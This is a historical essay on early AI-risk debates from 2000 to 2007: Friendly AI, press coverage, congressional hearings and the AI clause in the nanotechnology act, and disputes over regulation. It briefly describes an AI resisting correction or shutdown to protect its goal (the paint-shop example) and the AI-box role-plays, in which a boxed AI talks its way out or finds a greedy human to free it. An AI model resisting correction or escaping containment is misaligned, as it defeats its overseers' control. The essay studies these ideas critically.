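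Yudkowsky used "conservative" as a bridge engineer would, to mean planning for the heaviest load. His conservative assumptions were therefore that an AI would reach superintelligence in weeks or hours, would have its own nanotechnology, and would leave people no chance to repair a serious mistake. The reasoning is sound, because a safeguard that holds in the extreme case will probably hold in milder ones. But to a forecaster, the conservative assumption is that AI will improve slowly and that someone can always switch it off. A reader who missed Yudkowsky's definition would think he regarded the wildest scenario as the cautious forecast. He made this misreading easier by adding that he thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

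Just over half the treatise is about designing the AI's goals. About a dozen pages cover policy. In them, Yudkowsky predicts that any rules from Congress would be "completely unworkable", a prediction Bill Hibbard (2003) quoted in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. So Yudkowsky had mostly explained how to solve a problem that many of the people he hoped to reach did not yet believe existed.

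### The Wired News story

*Wired News* covered the draft on 19 April, the day after its release. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, Declan McCullagh (2001) described a "750 KB treatise" by a 21-year-old who had devoted his life to planning for computers far smarter than people. McCullagh gave the danger and the remedy two short paragraphs and spent much of the story on Yudkowsky and his movement. He reported that Yudkowsky had skipped high school and college, called himself a genius, and thought the Singularity might come as early as tomorrow. He also reported Yudkowsky's score of 1410 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and described it as not far below the average at Stanford or MIT. The story doesn't give Yudkowsky's age when he took the test, which by his own account was eleven.

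The most damaging lines were Yudkowsky's own, and few reporters would have left them out. In one essay he had written that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, "not humanity". McCullagh ended with a passage from another, in which Yudkowsky wrote that he thought he could save the world because he was the only one who could make the effort.

The experts McCullagh consulted were unimpressed. One well-known researcher, whom he did not name, called the treatise "worthless speculation" and asked to hear from the institute when it had running code. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, said he was not concerned at all. He thought building a reasonably intelligent system would be so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

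The institute agreed with Halevy about the size of the task but not about when to start. *What is Friendly AI?* also describes making an AI friendly as a small job compared with making an AI at all. Halevy saw no need to worry yet, while the institute compared the task to the Y2K bug, which programmers could have avoided with almost no effort if they had thought about four-digit years early enough. Neither side could test its estimate, since nobody had built such an AI, but the disagreement was easy to follow. McCullagh came close to presenting it when he quoted Yudkowsky as saying that if AI was fifty years away, people had fifty years to plan. But that remark comes much later in the story than Halevy's, and McCullagh didn't explain why planning early would take less work.

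McCullagh used one technical sentence from the treatise in a way that made no sense. After describing Asimov's laws, he wrote that Yudkowsky "takes it a step further" by expecting AI to appear first on symmetric-multiprocessing hardware (computers with several processors that share a memory). The hardware has nothing to do with laws for robots, and Yudkowsky had mentioned it only to say that Friendliness should also work on much less reliable machines.

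Yudkowsky wrote to McCullagh the same day, and McCullagh published part of the letter on Politech, his mailing list about politics and technology. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) liked the headline and the summary under it, but thought there was too much about him and almost nothing about what Friendly AI was. He would rather "turn grey and faceless" than let his life story get in the way. He did not object to the hostile quotation, but he wanted some detail, such as a mention of probabilistic supergoals, that would make readers who knew cognitive science want to learn more. He thought even a statement that Friendliness is what the AI wants to do, not something people impose on it, would have intrigued people.

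He was right about the balance of the story, and the plain statement was the better of his two suggestions because "probabilistic supergoals" would have meant nothing to most readers of *Wired News*. He also liked the headline, which is a little surprising, since two weeks later the institute complained in its own article that Hollywood had got AI all wrong.

### What programmers wanted

Programmers were among the people Yudkowsky most wanted to reach, and some sided with the anonymous researcher. On a mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to improve the human condition through technology, Eugene Leitl wrote that nothing convinces better than "a killer demo". Adrian Tymes agreed, and reminded Yudkowsky that he had offered many months earlier to help build part of the system and was still waiting for notes to work from. Tymes urged Yudkowsky to publish whatever he had, even if incomplete,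 while the publicity lasted.

Yudkowsky replied that the institute had one full-time worker, who was busy. He added that he had dropped everything to write a specific paper, with diagrams, in about a week when Ben Goertzel asked how to make Webmind, his company's AI, friendly. Webmind shut down soon afterward. The episode suggests that Yudkowsky could explain himself quickly to one reader with a definite question, but he found it harder to write for people whose questions he had to guess. Brian Atkins, Yudkowsky's co-founder at the institute, wondered whether to offer prizes for useful comments on the draft, perhaps a free lunch in Atlanta.

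Matthew Gingell, a student who had written a compiler, was blunter. He told Yudkowsky that he didn't need "a megabyte of philosophy" and wanted the fundamentals in a hundred words or less. He was asking about a programming language that the institute planned, but he also compared Friendly AI to discussing "what kind of airbag ought to go on an imaginary hydrogen bomb". This is a bit unfair, since engineers ought to think about safety before they build something, but it is a natural reaction from someone who hears about the safety measures before anyone has persuaded him that the AI itself is possible.

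Better writing could have met some of these complaints. Gingell, for example, might have read a two-page summary. But Leitl and the anonymous researcher wanted a working program, and in 2001 nobody had one that could show either the danger or the remedy. Yudkowsky found the demand exasperating. He told McCullagh that the institute said openly that it had no code and begged for money to write some, and that people got angry with it for not having code.

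### Harm without hatred, in three versions

The claim that an AI could destroy people without hating them got a little lost each time somebody retold it.

In the abstract of the treatise, Yudkowsky distinguishes an "uncaring" AI from a "hostile" one, and he soon gives an example of an uncaring AI with a harmless goal. Someone asks it to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved mathematical problem. The AI has nothing against anyone, but more computing power would help, so it turns the entire solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process.

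But Yudkowsky raises this as an objection that a sceptic might make to a one-paragraph definition of Friendliness, and he immediately answers it. He points out that everyone in the audience can see the outcome is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement might see it too. This is only a partial answer, because an AI could understand that people would object and still not care, which is why the treatise goes on to stress what the AI wants. A reader who had never thought about the danger got only one subordinate clause about it.

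*What is Friendly AI?* leaves out the Riemann case. Its opening definition contrasts Friendly AI with "malevolent" or "hostile" AI and no longer mentions AI that is merely uncaring. The article still explains why we shouldn't expect hatred from an AI, and its paint-shop AI is a clear example of a machine resisting correction without malice. But nobody gets hurt in that example, so a reader could understand all of it and still not see why such a machine should matter to the human species. One more sentence about what the AI might do to get more cars to paint would have helped a lot.

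McCullagh wrote that a sufficiently smart computer with the power to harm people "may decide it doesn't need us or want us around". The first part describes something close to indifference, but the second gives the computer a motive and brings back the hostile robot of the films. He worked from the April draft and published within a day of its release, so he may never have seen the Riemann passage.

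McCullagh's story twice quotes Yudkowsky on matter being put to new uses. In one quotation, Yudkowsky wonders whether Singularities "disassemble us for spare atoms", which McCullagh used to show where his loyalties lay. In the other, he imagines the Earth and Sun reshaped into computing elements, which McCullagh used to show how soon he expected it all to happen. Readers could not tell from the story that indifference would be the cause of such outcomes.

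Technical difficulty explains little of this. A writer can explain in one plain sentence that an AI with a harmless goal might use up what people need to live. Probabilistic supergoals are much harder to explain, but they are part of the remedy, and a newspaper reader could have understood the danger without them.

### Future shock levels

By 1998 Yudkowsky was sorting people by "future shock level", the most radical technology they could accept calmly. Virtual reality was level one, medical immortality level two, and nanotechnology and the copying of minds into computers level three. Superintelligence was level four, which gave the SL4 mailing list its name. Yudkowsky held that you can't introduce people to an idea more than one level above their own, because even if they believe you, they will be frightened.

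By that rule, the argument for Friendly AI was far out of reach for a newspaper reader at level zero. This fitted the choice of audiences in *The Plan to Singularity*, which also allowed that introductory pages and printed material might tone down the message. Yudkowsky saw no point in toning down the advanced websites, because opponents would accuse the movement of plotting the end of humanity whatever it wrote. But reporters could read the advanced pages too, and McCullagh found some of his most startling quotations in Yudkowsky's online essays.

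The Foresight Institute's notice *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* recommended the scale for "memetic engineering", or designing ideas to spread, and suggested rewording the level-four ideas to make them friendlier to newcomers. In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that almost everyone was using the scale to describe what fascinated people, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them.

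The scale is sensible enough as advice about pacing, though nobody seems to have tested it. But it makes disagreement look like fright. In March 2001 Yudkowsky dismissed some critics as useless, saying that asking tough questions took native intelligence and "future-shock-adaption", and that these people were "just panicking over the basics". A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Shock levels are point estimates*, raises a different problem. People treated the higher levels as more correct and expected careful thinkers to move up them over time, but someone who can predict that more thought will raise their estimate should raise it now.

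The critics of April 2001 don't fit the theory well either. Halevy thought the problem was remote and Gingell thought the whole subject was vague, and neither was frightened of Friendly AI. Presenting the future more gently would not have helped with either complaint. The two critics were technical people, so their reactions are poor evidence about the general public, but Yudkowsky was trying to recruit technical people.

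### The AI-box role-plays

People often suggested keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with only a text channel to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. Vinge had argued years earlier that a fast enough mind would talk its way out, and the usual reply was that the programmers could always refuse. As a kind of demonstration, Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, offered anyone who believed this a private online chat of at least two hours, in which he would play the AI and they would play the gatekeeper. He would pay them if they didn't let him out. Nathan Russell accepted in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let him out, McFadzean after about four hours.

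Nobody else could read the conversations, because the rules barred both players from revealing anything except the outcome unless both agreed. When a list member asked for the transcripts, Yudkowsky explained that he didn't want people to read them and conclude that they themselves would not have been convinced. He thought people who didn't know what had happened would find it harder to believe that it couldn't happen to them.

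This reasoning has some merit. An argument that persuades one person often looks weak to another, and a published transcript would have led people to dispute one particular argument, when the claim was about persuasion in general. But the secrecy required people to trust Yudkowsky and two gatekeepers from the same small circle of enthusiasts. The people he most needed to persuade had asked for running code, and they had the least reason to trust a result they could not inspect.

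Reactions on the list varied. Michael Wiik called the exercise ridiculous and couldn't see what it would prove. Yudkowsky answered that it would prove wrong the people who could not imagine changing their minds. Hal Finney was impressed, and would never have believed that two hours of talk could change a gatekeeper's mind. But he too told Yudkowsky he wondered how committed the gatekeepers had really been. He proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that outsiders could check how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was without breaking the secrecy. Yudkowsky promised to suggest it next time and added the proposal to his web page about the role-plays.

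If the reports are honest, the two results are evidence against the claim that nobody could persuade a determined person through a text channel. They also make it plausible that a much cleverer machine could persuade at least some people. They don't show that it could persuade everyone, and a gatekeeper in a game loses at most $20 by giving in, while a real one might be risking everybody's life. On the same web page, Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he later played three more times and lost twice. The losses make the wins easier to believe, since someone inventing results would be unlikely to include defeats, but they also make the method look less powerful.

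The secrecy also meant that people who heard about the role-plays knew some argument had worked but not what it was. They could repeat the anecdote to their friends but couldn't explain how he did it.

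## 2000–2007: How governments heard about machines smarter than people

On the evening of 17 May 2000, Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, gave a speech in the House of Representatives about trade with China and the World Bank. In the last minutes, he turned to machines smarter than people, a subject that he admitted had him "stumped". According to the Congressional Record (2000), his staff had advised him not to raise it, because he would be the only person talking about it and would "look weird".

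Sherman called the topic "engineered intelligence" because he knew of no existing name for it. He thought it was as important to humanity's future as nuclear proliferation, environmental catastrophe and overpopulation. He planned to introduce a bill to create a national commission on it, and he invited colleagues to dinner to work out the bill's form.

Sherman spent much of the speech on biology. He said engineers might produce an animal much smarter than a guide dog but less self-aware than a person, and people would have to decide whether they had made a better dog or a race of slaves. Within twenty, thirty or fifty years, engineers might also produce a species smarter than any human who had ever lived. He then raised the same questions about computers. Some people would argue that the Constitution should protect a thinking machine, and a machine considerably smarter than people might or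 might not accept humans as its peers or masters.

That last remark was the closest Sherman came to the danger that Good and Vinge had described. He didn't explain why a machine might reject its masters, and he didn't mention self-improvement. He did mention a book about machines capable of spirituality, presumably Kurzweil's, so he had come across at least the popular version of the idea. Joy's article was about two months old, but Sherman didn't mention it, and the timing alone doesn't show that it prompted the speech.

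Sherman's best argument was that work on the ethics of engineered intelligence should start before the science, because he expected the ethics to take longer. Einstein and others had told President Roosevelt about the possibility of a nuclear bomb only a few years before one existed, and people were still struggling to work out the rules. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of what goals machines will have. It also gave legislators something to do, whereas Vinge had told them that no law would help. Sherman could concede that all this was science fiction and still ask people "a lot smarter" than himself to spend a few years thinking about it.

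Congress never created the commission. Three years later, a bill to fund nanotechnology gave Sherman another opening.

### The hearing of April 2003

The House Committee on Science held a hearing on 9 April 2003 about how nanotechnology might affect society. The transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), begins with a charter, which is a background paper for members. The charter cites two popular works, Joy's article and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, in which swarms of tiny robots reproduce, evolve and hunt people. According to the charter, Joy energised a debate and Crichton brought Joy's concerns to a wider public, but many experts considered Joy's predictions science fiction.

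The charter is good evidence that Joy's article had reached Congress, but its summary differs from the article. Joy had warned about robots, engineered germs and molecular machines, any of which might copy itself. According to the charter, he warned that these technologies could converge to produce "intelligent, self-replicating, nanoscale robots", which is close to the plot of *Prey*. The summary leaves out the possibility of an ordinary computer that can outthink people.

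The citation also doesn't show that Joy or Crichton caused the hearing. A 2001 National Science Foundation workshop had recommended research on nanotechnology's effects on society, and the National Academy of Sciences did the same in 2002. The committee might well have held the same hearing if neither man had written about nanotechnology.

Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman, opened by calling "gray goo" the most extravagant fear about nanotechnology and said he did not share it. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, said that some of the concerns seemed like science fiction but that the health effects of tiny particles were a real issue. A witness who wanted to talk about superhuman machines would therefore have started at a disadvantage.

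None of the four witnesses had come to do that. Kurzweil was the only one who had built AI systems, and he mainly argued against giving up nanotechnology. In his written statement, he predicted that computers would exceed the computing capacity of the human brain in the 2020s, but he listed this among the attractions of a coming "golden age". The other witnesses were Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group; Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; and Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice University on nanotechnology and the environment. The Singularity Institute had no witness there, and Yudkowsky had hoped in his plan of 2000 to keep politicians out of the matter.

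Colvin called nanobots a distraction from more mundane problems that already existed. Anyone who had used sunscreen in the past year had probably put nanoscale ceramics on their skin, and nobody knew whether this was a cause for concern. A silver bracelet is harmless, but people who eat enough nanoscale silver turn blue. She warned that a new technology can go from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt", as she thought genetically modified food had.

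The government planned to spend nearly a billion dollars on nanotechnology that year, and Colvin guessed that less than one per cent would go to studying its effects on society and the environment. When the Environmental Protection Agency invited proposals, it received over a hundred for applications of nanotechnology and only a handful for research on its environmental impact. She asked Congress to reserve five per cent of the research budget for such studies, following the example of the Human Genome Project, which had set aside three to five per cent for ethical, legal and social questions.

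Colvin offered lawmakers a product, an experiment that somebody could run the next year and a sum of money. The case for worrying about AI gave them very little to work with by comparison. Colvin also thought that studying the distant future was close to hopeless because it could go so many ways, which was a reasonable view for a chemist to take of nanotechnology. But she wanted nanotechnologists to do all the forecasting and social scientists to study only the consequences of what they forecast. Under that plan, chemists and physicists with no special knowledge of machine intelligence would have decided whether it was worth studying.

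Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, didn't want social scientists involved. He complained that the witnesses would put sociology and literature majors in charge of setting goals for engineers. He expected review panels to give a platform to the "nuts" who had turned Europe against genetically modified crops, and to end up screening every discovery. Colvin replied that only an economist or an anthropologist could work out how a new device might disrupt a poor country's culture. Kurzweil welcomed debate but shared Rohrabacher's worry about regulation. Winner wanted panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, because he had seen ethicists become too close to the researchers they were supposed to evaluate.

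Sherman spoke next. He called intelligence the most explosive thing in the universe, since it had produced the fusion bomb, and wondered whether the next intelligence would be our prodigy, our competitor or a bit of both. His five minutes were up, so he asked each witness to shout out how many years nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. He advised them to pick a number large enough that no one would hold them to it.

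Kurzweil said 26 years and Colvin said 45. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never." Peterson said 25 to 30 years and added that she was surprised the question had come up there.

The three estimates of when machines might surpass people ranged from 2028 to 2048, but they are poor evidence of expert opinion. Sherman had just told the panel that Kurzweil expected it in roughly thirty years, which may have pulled the other answers towards that figure. Only Kurzweil worked on AI, and nobody had time to give a reason. The estimates are useful mainly as a record that three witnesses told a congressional committee this might happen within the lifetimes of many of those in the room.

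Winner was the only witness who saw the prospect as a reason for alarm. He thought the public would be profoundly distressed to learn that researchers were working towards a successor to the human species, and he asked why taxpayers should fund it. Kurzweil answered that people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains, and that the technology would enhance the human species rather than replace it. The discussion had turned to whether people should merge with machines, and no one asked whether people could control a machine that stayed separate.

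Another Democrat, David Wu of Oregon, asked how a microscopic machine could copy itself when nobody had built a large one that could. Kurzweil pointed to the ribosomes in living cells, which assemble proteins, and conceded that self-replicating machines were several generations of technology away. Peterson added that molecular parts are identical down to the atom, which makes some of the engineering easier. Wu wasn't fully satisfied, but his question was useful because it got the witnesses to explain a mechanism. Nobody asked them how a machine would come to have goals that its makers didn't want.

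The press did not report Sherman's question either. The day after the hearing, Winner (2003) posted a *USA Today* story about it on his blog. The reporter covered modified food, bioterrorism and the need for research on social effects, but did not mention machines that surpass people.

### From "nonhuman intelligence" to the law

The committee amended the nanotechnology bill on 1 May 2003. Sherman had two proposals. The first would have required the government to spend five per cent of its nanotechnology research budget on social and ethical questions, as Colvin had suggested. That was about $118 million of the $2.36 billion the bill authorised over three years. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reports that some members supported him, but the committee voted it down after a spirited argument about whether Congress should fix an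 amount at all.

The committee accepted the second proposal, which cost nothing and added the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence" to the concerns that researchers should study. In its announcement, which SpaceNews carried, the committee called this a clarification. Sherman and another Democrat, Chris Bell of Texas, also got the committee to require annual reports so that Congress could track what agencies were doing about social and ethical concerns.

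When the full House debated the bill on 7 May, most speakers talked about a trillion-dollar market and the universities in their districts. Sherman warned that engineers might create intelligences that would protect us, compete with us or keep us as pets. According to the Congressional Record (2003), he had offered to prolong his remarks until the chairman's next speakers arrived. He didn't expect the issues to arise that decade, but he thought people would need more than a decade to work out how to handle them.

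The House also added Winner's citizens' panels. *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress*, a post on his blog Technopolis, reproduces the passage as the House approved it. The panels appear a few lines below the phrase "nonhuman intelligence".

President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act (Public Law 108-153) on 3 December 2003. It requires the national nanotechnology programme to ensure that people consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns as the technology develops. Those concerns include the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The clause is still in section 7501 of the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018).

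The new wording made it clearer to a reader of the law what kind of technology had caused concern. "Nonhuman intelligence" could describe Sherman's engineered animals, and perhaps ordinary animals or a chess program. The final phrase specifies AI that surpasses people, which is where the argument about losing control begins.

The clause became weaker in other ways. The House had wanted the programme to ensure that concerns "will be addressed", while the final law requires only that they "are considered". Read literally, the House text also covered the possible development of nonhuman intelligence by any means. The law covers the use of nanotechnology to develop superhuman AI, so an official could reasonably decide that it did not apply to dangerous software, because software is not nanotechnology. An official who wanted to include AI could have replied that the software would run on computer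 chips, whose parts, as Kurzweil had told the committee, were already small enough to count as nanotechnology by some definitions. The clause did not require this broader reading. It also set no rules for people building AI, whereas the regulation that Bill Hibbard drafted would have.

The reporting requirement stayed in the law, but with a similar weakness. Each year the programme must tell Congress how much it spends on social, ethical and environmental concerns. The law groups these activities together, so an agency could comply by spending the whole amount on testing sunscreen.

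AI appears in the law a second time. Section 7504 orders a one-time study of whether the country needs standards, guidelines or strategies for developing nanotechnology responsibly. It lists six topics:

1. self-replicating machines
2. the release of such machines into nature
3. encryption
4. defensive technologies
5. the enhancement of human intelligence
6. the use of nanotechnology in developing AI

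The first four items resemble the safeguards against runaway replicators that Kurzweil had discussed in his written testimony, which described encryption as a way to keep a replicator from passing on its instructions. AI was the last item on the list, which was mostly about gray goo.

### What the clause led to

The assignment went to the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the government on behalf of the national academies. Its review, *A Matter of Size*, came out in 2006. The *Statement of Task*, an appendix to the review, repeats all six topics word for word, so the review committee knew that Congress had asked about AI. The review's main recommendation on responsible development was to expand research on how nanomaterials affect health, safety and the environment, the hazards Colvin had stressed.

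This was a sensible priority for experts on nanotechnology, because the products were on sale and toxicologists knew how to test them. Nanotechnology may be relevant to superhuman AI, but expertise in it gave the committee little insight into the questions such AI would raise.

The clause seems to have led to little or no further work on AI. The best evidence comes from Sherman, who had good reason to mention any such work. In *Engineered Intelligence*, the text of a December 2007 speech that he updated in 2013, Sherman (2007) cites the 2003 hearing as his source for when machines will surpass people. He cites no study that came out of the law, and he ends by urging the best minds in philosophy, science, ethics and theology to turn to the subject "Now".

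The clause achieved little because it came with no budget, no office responsible for it and no deadline beyond that of a single study. Sherman had asked for money, but the committee gave him only the wording. Funding might not have achieved much either, since very few researchers in 2003 knew how to study the problem, but it would have given some of them a reason to try.

Even so, the clause was an unusual achievement. Sherman's staff had expected people to find the topic weird, and within four years Congress had written superhuman AI into a federal law. The advocates of Friendly AI had no visible part in this. A legislator did it by adding a few words to a popular bill on another subject, which may also be why the words had so little effect.

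### Sherman's later case, and the jokes about it

Sherman's staff were right about the ridicule, at least some of the time. At a later meeting of the Science Committee, he asked for a discussion, and perhaps a report, about steering future researchers towards supercomputers that would avoid "self-awareness" and "ambition". *Brad Sherman*, a post on the political gossip site Wonkette, took the story from *Inside Higher Ed* and ran it under a headline about protecting your family from "the Robot Menace". It joked that electing robots to Congress was the surest way to keep them free of self-awareness, ambition and intelligence.

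It's a decent joke, aimed at Congress as much as at Sherman. But the headline made his worry sound like a fear of hostile movie robots, although he was asking for machines with no ambition of any kind. The writer didn't dispute his forecast or his remedy.

By the 2007 speech, Sherman understood the argument much better than he had in 2000. He gave Good's argument from self-improvement, that intelligent computers would help people design more intelligent ones in "a positive feedback loop". He also answered people who thought a malevolent computer would be harmless as long as it stayed in its box, saying that some humans would sell hands to Beelzebub "in return for a good stock tip".

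Unlike Yudkowsky's secret role-plays, this version gave people a motive they could recognise and repeat to others. It shows how a real box might fail, since the computer would need to find only one greedy person, but it proves nothing about a determined and honest gatekeeper.

His reasoning about what machines want was less sure. He took comfort in the idea that a computer could be intelligent, and even self-aware, without being ambitious, by which he meant having a survival instinct and a desire to affect the world to survive. His washing machine didn't care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse seemed to. Evolution had made living things ambitious because microbes that didn't try to survive had died out, and nobody had bred computers that way. He had therefore urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop useful computers without self-awareness, or at least without ambition.

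The first half of this is what the Singularity Institute had been trying to teach people about machines and human instincts. But even without a survival instinct, the institute's paint-shop AI would resist a new goal, and could resist being switched off, because either would get in the way of its work. So a computer might act as if it were ambitious because it was good at its job, and DARPA could not prevent this by leaving the instinct out. Sherman understood most of the argument but missed this step, which its advocates had also found hardest to explain.

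His account of the expert evidence also changed. He told the 2007 audience that the witnesses at the hearing had reached a consensus that in roughly 25 years a computer would exceed human intelligence and pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The witnesses had not mentioned the Turing test in answer to his question. Their lowest estimate was 25 years, another was 45, and one witness gave no number. The National Science Foundation's summary, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), reported the answers more carefully as 25 to 45 years, with Winner hoping it would never happen. The *Inside Higher Ed* story that Wonkette quoted also gave a figure of about 25 years and attributed it to "the opinions of experts". Within a few years, four hurried replies were being presented as an expert forecast,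 mainly because he kept repeating the lowest estimate.

Sherman's proposal was more ambitious than the law he had helped to write. He thought that, with planning, people could have the benefits of supercomputers and bioengineering without creating new levels of intelligence, and could then "pause" and decide whether they wanted a new intelligent species. This is a mild form of relinquishment. He didn't explain who would enforce it or how anyone would recognise the point at which to stop. He was still giving speeches and offering amendments on the subject nearly two decades later.

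### The Singularity reaches Congress

In March 2007, Jim Saxton, the senior Republican on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, released a study that mentioned the Singularity. The committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007) divides the technology's future into stages. Mihail Roco, an official who had led the government's nanotechnology planning, had identified four, from stain-resistant fabrics to molecular devices. The study adds a possible fifth, under the heading "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)". The Foresight Institute's *Visionary Congressional report on nanotechnology* names Joseph Kennedy, a senior economist, as the study's apparent author.

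Kennedy began with the mistaken claim that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where its growth rate becomes "almost infinite", which he said people often call the Singularity. A quantity that doubles every year keeps doubling at the same rate, and although it becomes enormous, it is finite on every date. Only a quantity that grows faster than exponentially can reach infinity at a definite time.

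If a computer's ability *y* improves at a rate proportional to *y*, it grows exponentially. But if better computers are also better at finding improvements, the rate might be proportional to *y*², and then *y* = 1/(*T* − *t*) in suitable units, which goes to infinity as the time *t* approaches *T*. No real machine could follow that curve all the way, because it would run out of energy and materials. The difference still matters to the argument, because exponential progress in hardware was familiar by 2007, and Good had added the idea that machines might speed up their own improvement.

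Kennedy did include that idea among three assumptions behind the forecast. The first was that competition and demand would keep driving technology forward. The second was that intelligent machines would begin to make discoveries too complex for people. The third was that technology could solve most current problems, including scarcity, ill health and environmental damage, and that computers would find any solutions people didn't. He didn't discuss whether computers able to solve these problems would do so. His reference for all this was Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. This choice suggests that three years of research under the nanotechnology act had not given him a better source on superhuman AI.

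Readers noticed the study's optimism. Bergeson's short article *Joint Economic Committee of Congress Releases a New Study on Nanotechnology* (2007) called the study extremely positive. Technology Law Source's *Congressional paper supports NNI* (2007) said that the study "disposes of existential concerns" such as grey goo. *The Singularity Hits Congress* (2007), a delighted post on the blog Documenting the Coming Singularity, concluded that someone in Congress "gets it".

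Kennedy drew on Kurzweil's hopeful version. In his section on the Singularity, he wrote that machines might overtake people and that this could make everyone rich and healthy. Sherman had been telling the same Congress since 2000 that such machines might replace people. The two accounts agreed on almost everything except whether to worry, but it was Kennedy's that had a committee's name on the cover.

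### Europe, Britain and South Korea

Other governments also considered intelligent machines in these years but asked different questions. In 2004 an expert group advising the European Commission published *Converging Technologies: Shaping the Future of European Societies*, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur. It was partly a reply to a 2002 American report that had promoted merging nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to improve human performance. The European group preferred engineering "for the mind" to engineering "of the mind", so it favoured tools that help people think over alterations to their brains. It mainly asked what purposes the new technologies should serve and how society should choose those purposes. This approach leaves room for public debate but assumes that people will still be able to choose.

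The British government's Office of Science and Innovation commissioned about 250 short papers on what might happen over the next fifty years and released them in December 2006. One, *Utopian Dream or Rise of the Machines?*, considered whether robots might one day demand rights. It suggested that robots with full rights might have to pay taxes and do military service, and that the state might owe them income support, housing and repairs as a form of healthcare.

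The problem in the paper is what people would owe to robots, although the title mentions the rise of the machines. A robot that petitions for housing benefit has accepted the state's authority, which Vinge doubted a superhuman machine would do. The following spring, some British robotics researchers complained that the paper was poorly informed and distracted people from more pressing matters, such as military robots that might decide for themselves whom to attack.

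In March 2007 South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it was drawing up a Robot Ethics Charter. The country was investing heavily in household robots, and officials expected them to become much more intelligent soon. A team of five, including futurists and a science fiction writer, would set standards for manufacturers and users to prevent harm to people and abuse of robots. The team also planned to cover illegal uses and the personal data that robots collect.

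Of the three, the Korean plan came closest to the question of control, because it aimed to keep robots under human command. News reports suggested that the charter might draw on Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. An engineer given such a law would still have to work out how to make a robot follow it once the robot was clever enough to find ways around it. Yudkowsky had spent most of his treatise on that part of the problem.

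## 2003: The dispute over regulation and public involvement

On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard posted a critique of the Singularity Institute to two mailing lists, SL4 and AGI. Hibbard was a computer scientist at the Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison, Wisconsin, and had written a book about superintelligent machines. He agreed with the institute that such machines could be disastrous, but he thought only an organised public could make them safe. The institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with him for three weeks, thought the public would mostly get in the way, which implied that explaining the danger to ordinary people was hardly worthwhile.

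### The institute's early view

Yudkowsky had given his reasons for opposing regulation in the policy pages of *Creating Friendly AI*. He expected any committee to enforce whichever guidelines sounded most plausible, and the proposals he kept hearing were for something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", in the spirit of Asimov's laws. His central idea was an AI that treats its orders as evidence of what people want, and people who favored such proposals would probably see that as a loophole to close.

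Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could check compliance with a law requiring Friendly AI. An inspector can check whether a nanotechnological replicator's blueprint is encrypted, but he compared requiring Friendly AI to requiring programmers to write modular code (code built from separable parts). Programmers who don't understand modularity will write code that looks modular and isn't. He thought a review board would do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but he worried about the chaos it would cause in all the others. He preferred to trust that the smartest researchers would have the most advanced projects.

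That trust is hard to reconcile with his argument against Joy's ban, which was that cheaper computers would eventually let a lone hacker build AI. We can expect the smartest researchers to lead only while the problem is still hard. Yudkowsky saw this, and wrote that if money came to matter more than brains, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. His plan therefore did include persuading researchers.

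He expected less from everyone else. Public approval might speed up AI and bring donations to nonprofit projects. Disapproval would most likely come from a technophobic panic, which would produce bad laws and discredit all AI, including Friendly AI. He thought public misinformation might well peak at the worst possible time. An advocacy group that warned people only about realistic dangers would do much less harm, but he considered it "spectacularly unlikely" that the opponents of technology would produce one. He did not suggest that the institute issue such a warning itself, although it understood the realistic dangers better than almost anyone.

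### Hibbard's case

Hibbard thought all this relied on the wrong people, because researchers would not own the machines. He argued that wealthy organisations would get hold of any breakthrough. Researchers would publish it, sell it or make it for an employer, or a government would seize it, as he said had happened to research on codes in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing five billion dollars, and the owners to choose the AIs' goals. A company would want profits, and a government would want political and military power.

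He thought the dangerous AIs were those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. This must have sounded odd in 2003, when most people's computers could barely hold a conversation.

He based his remedy on the history of cars, household chemicals and pollution, where governments restrained powerful companies because voters demanded it. He therefore wanted a strong public movement and an agency that would monitor AI development and enforce rules.

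He also complained that the institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. A company could define them to suit itself and still claim to have followed the guidelines.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky replied within a day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), a subject line both men kept for the rest of the month (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation). He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that "The problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that people who believe AIs simply do as they are told will think the big question is who gives the orders. But nobody knew how to make an AI reliably pursue any chosen goal, so people fighting over its values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

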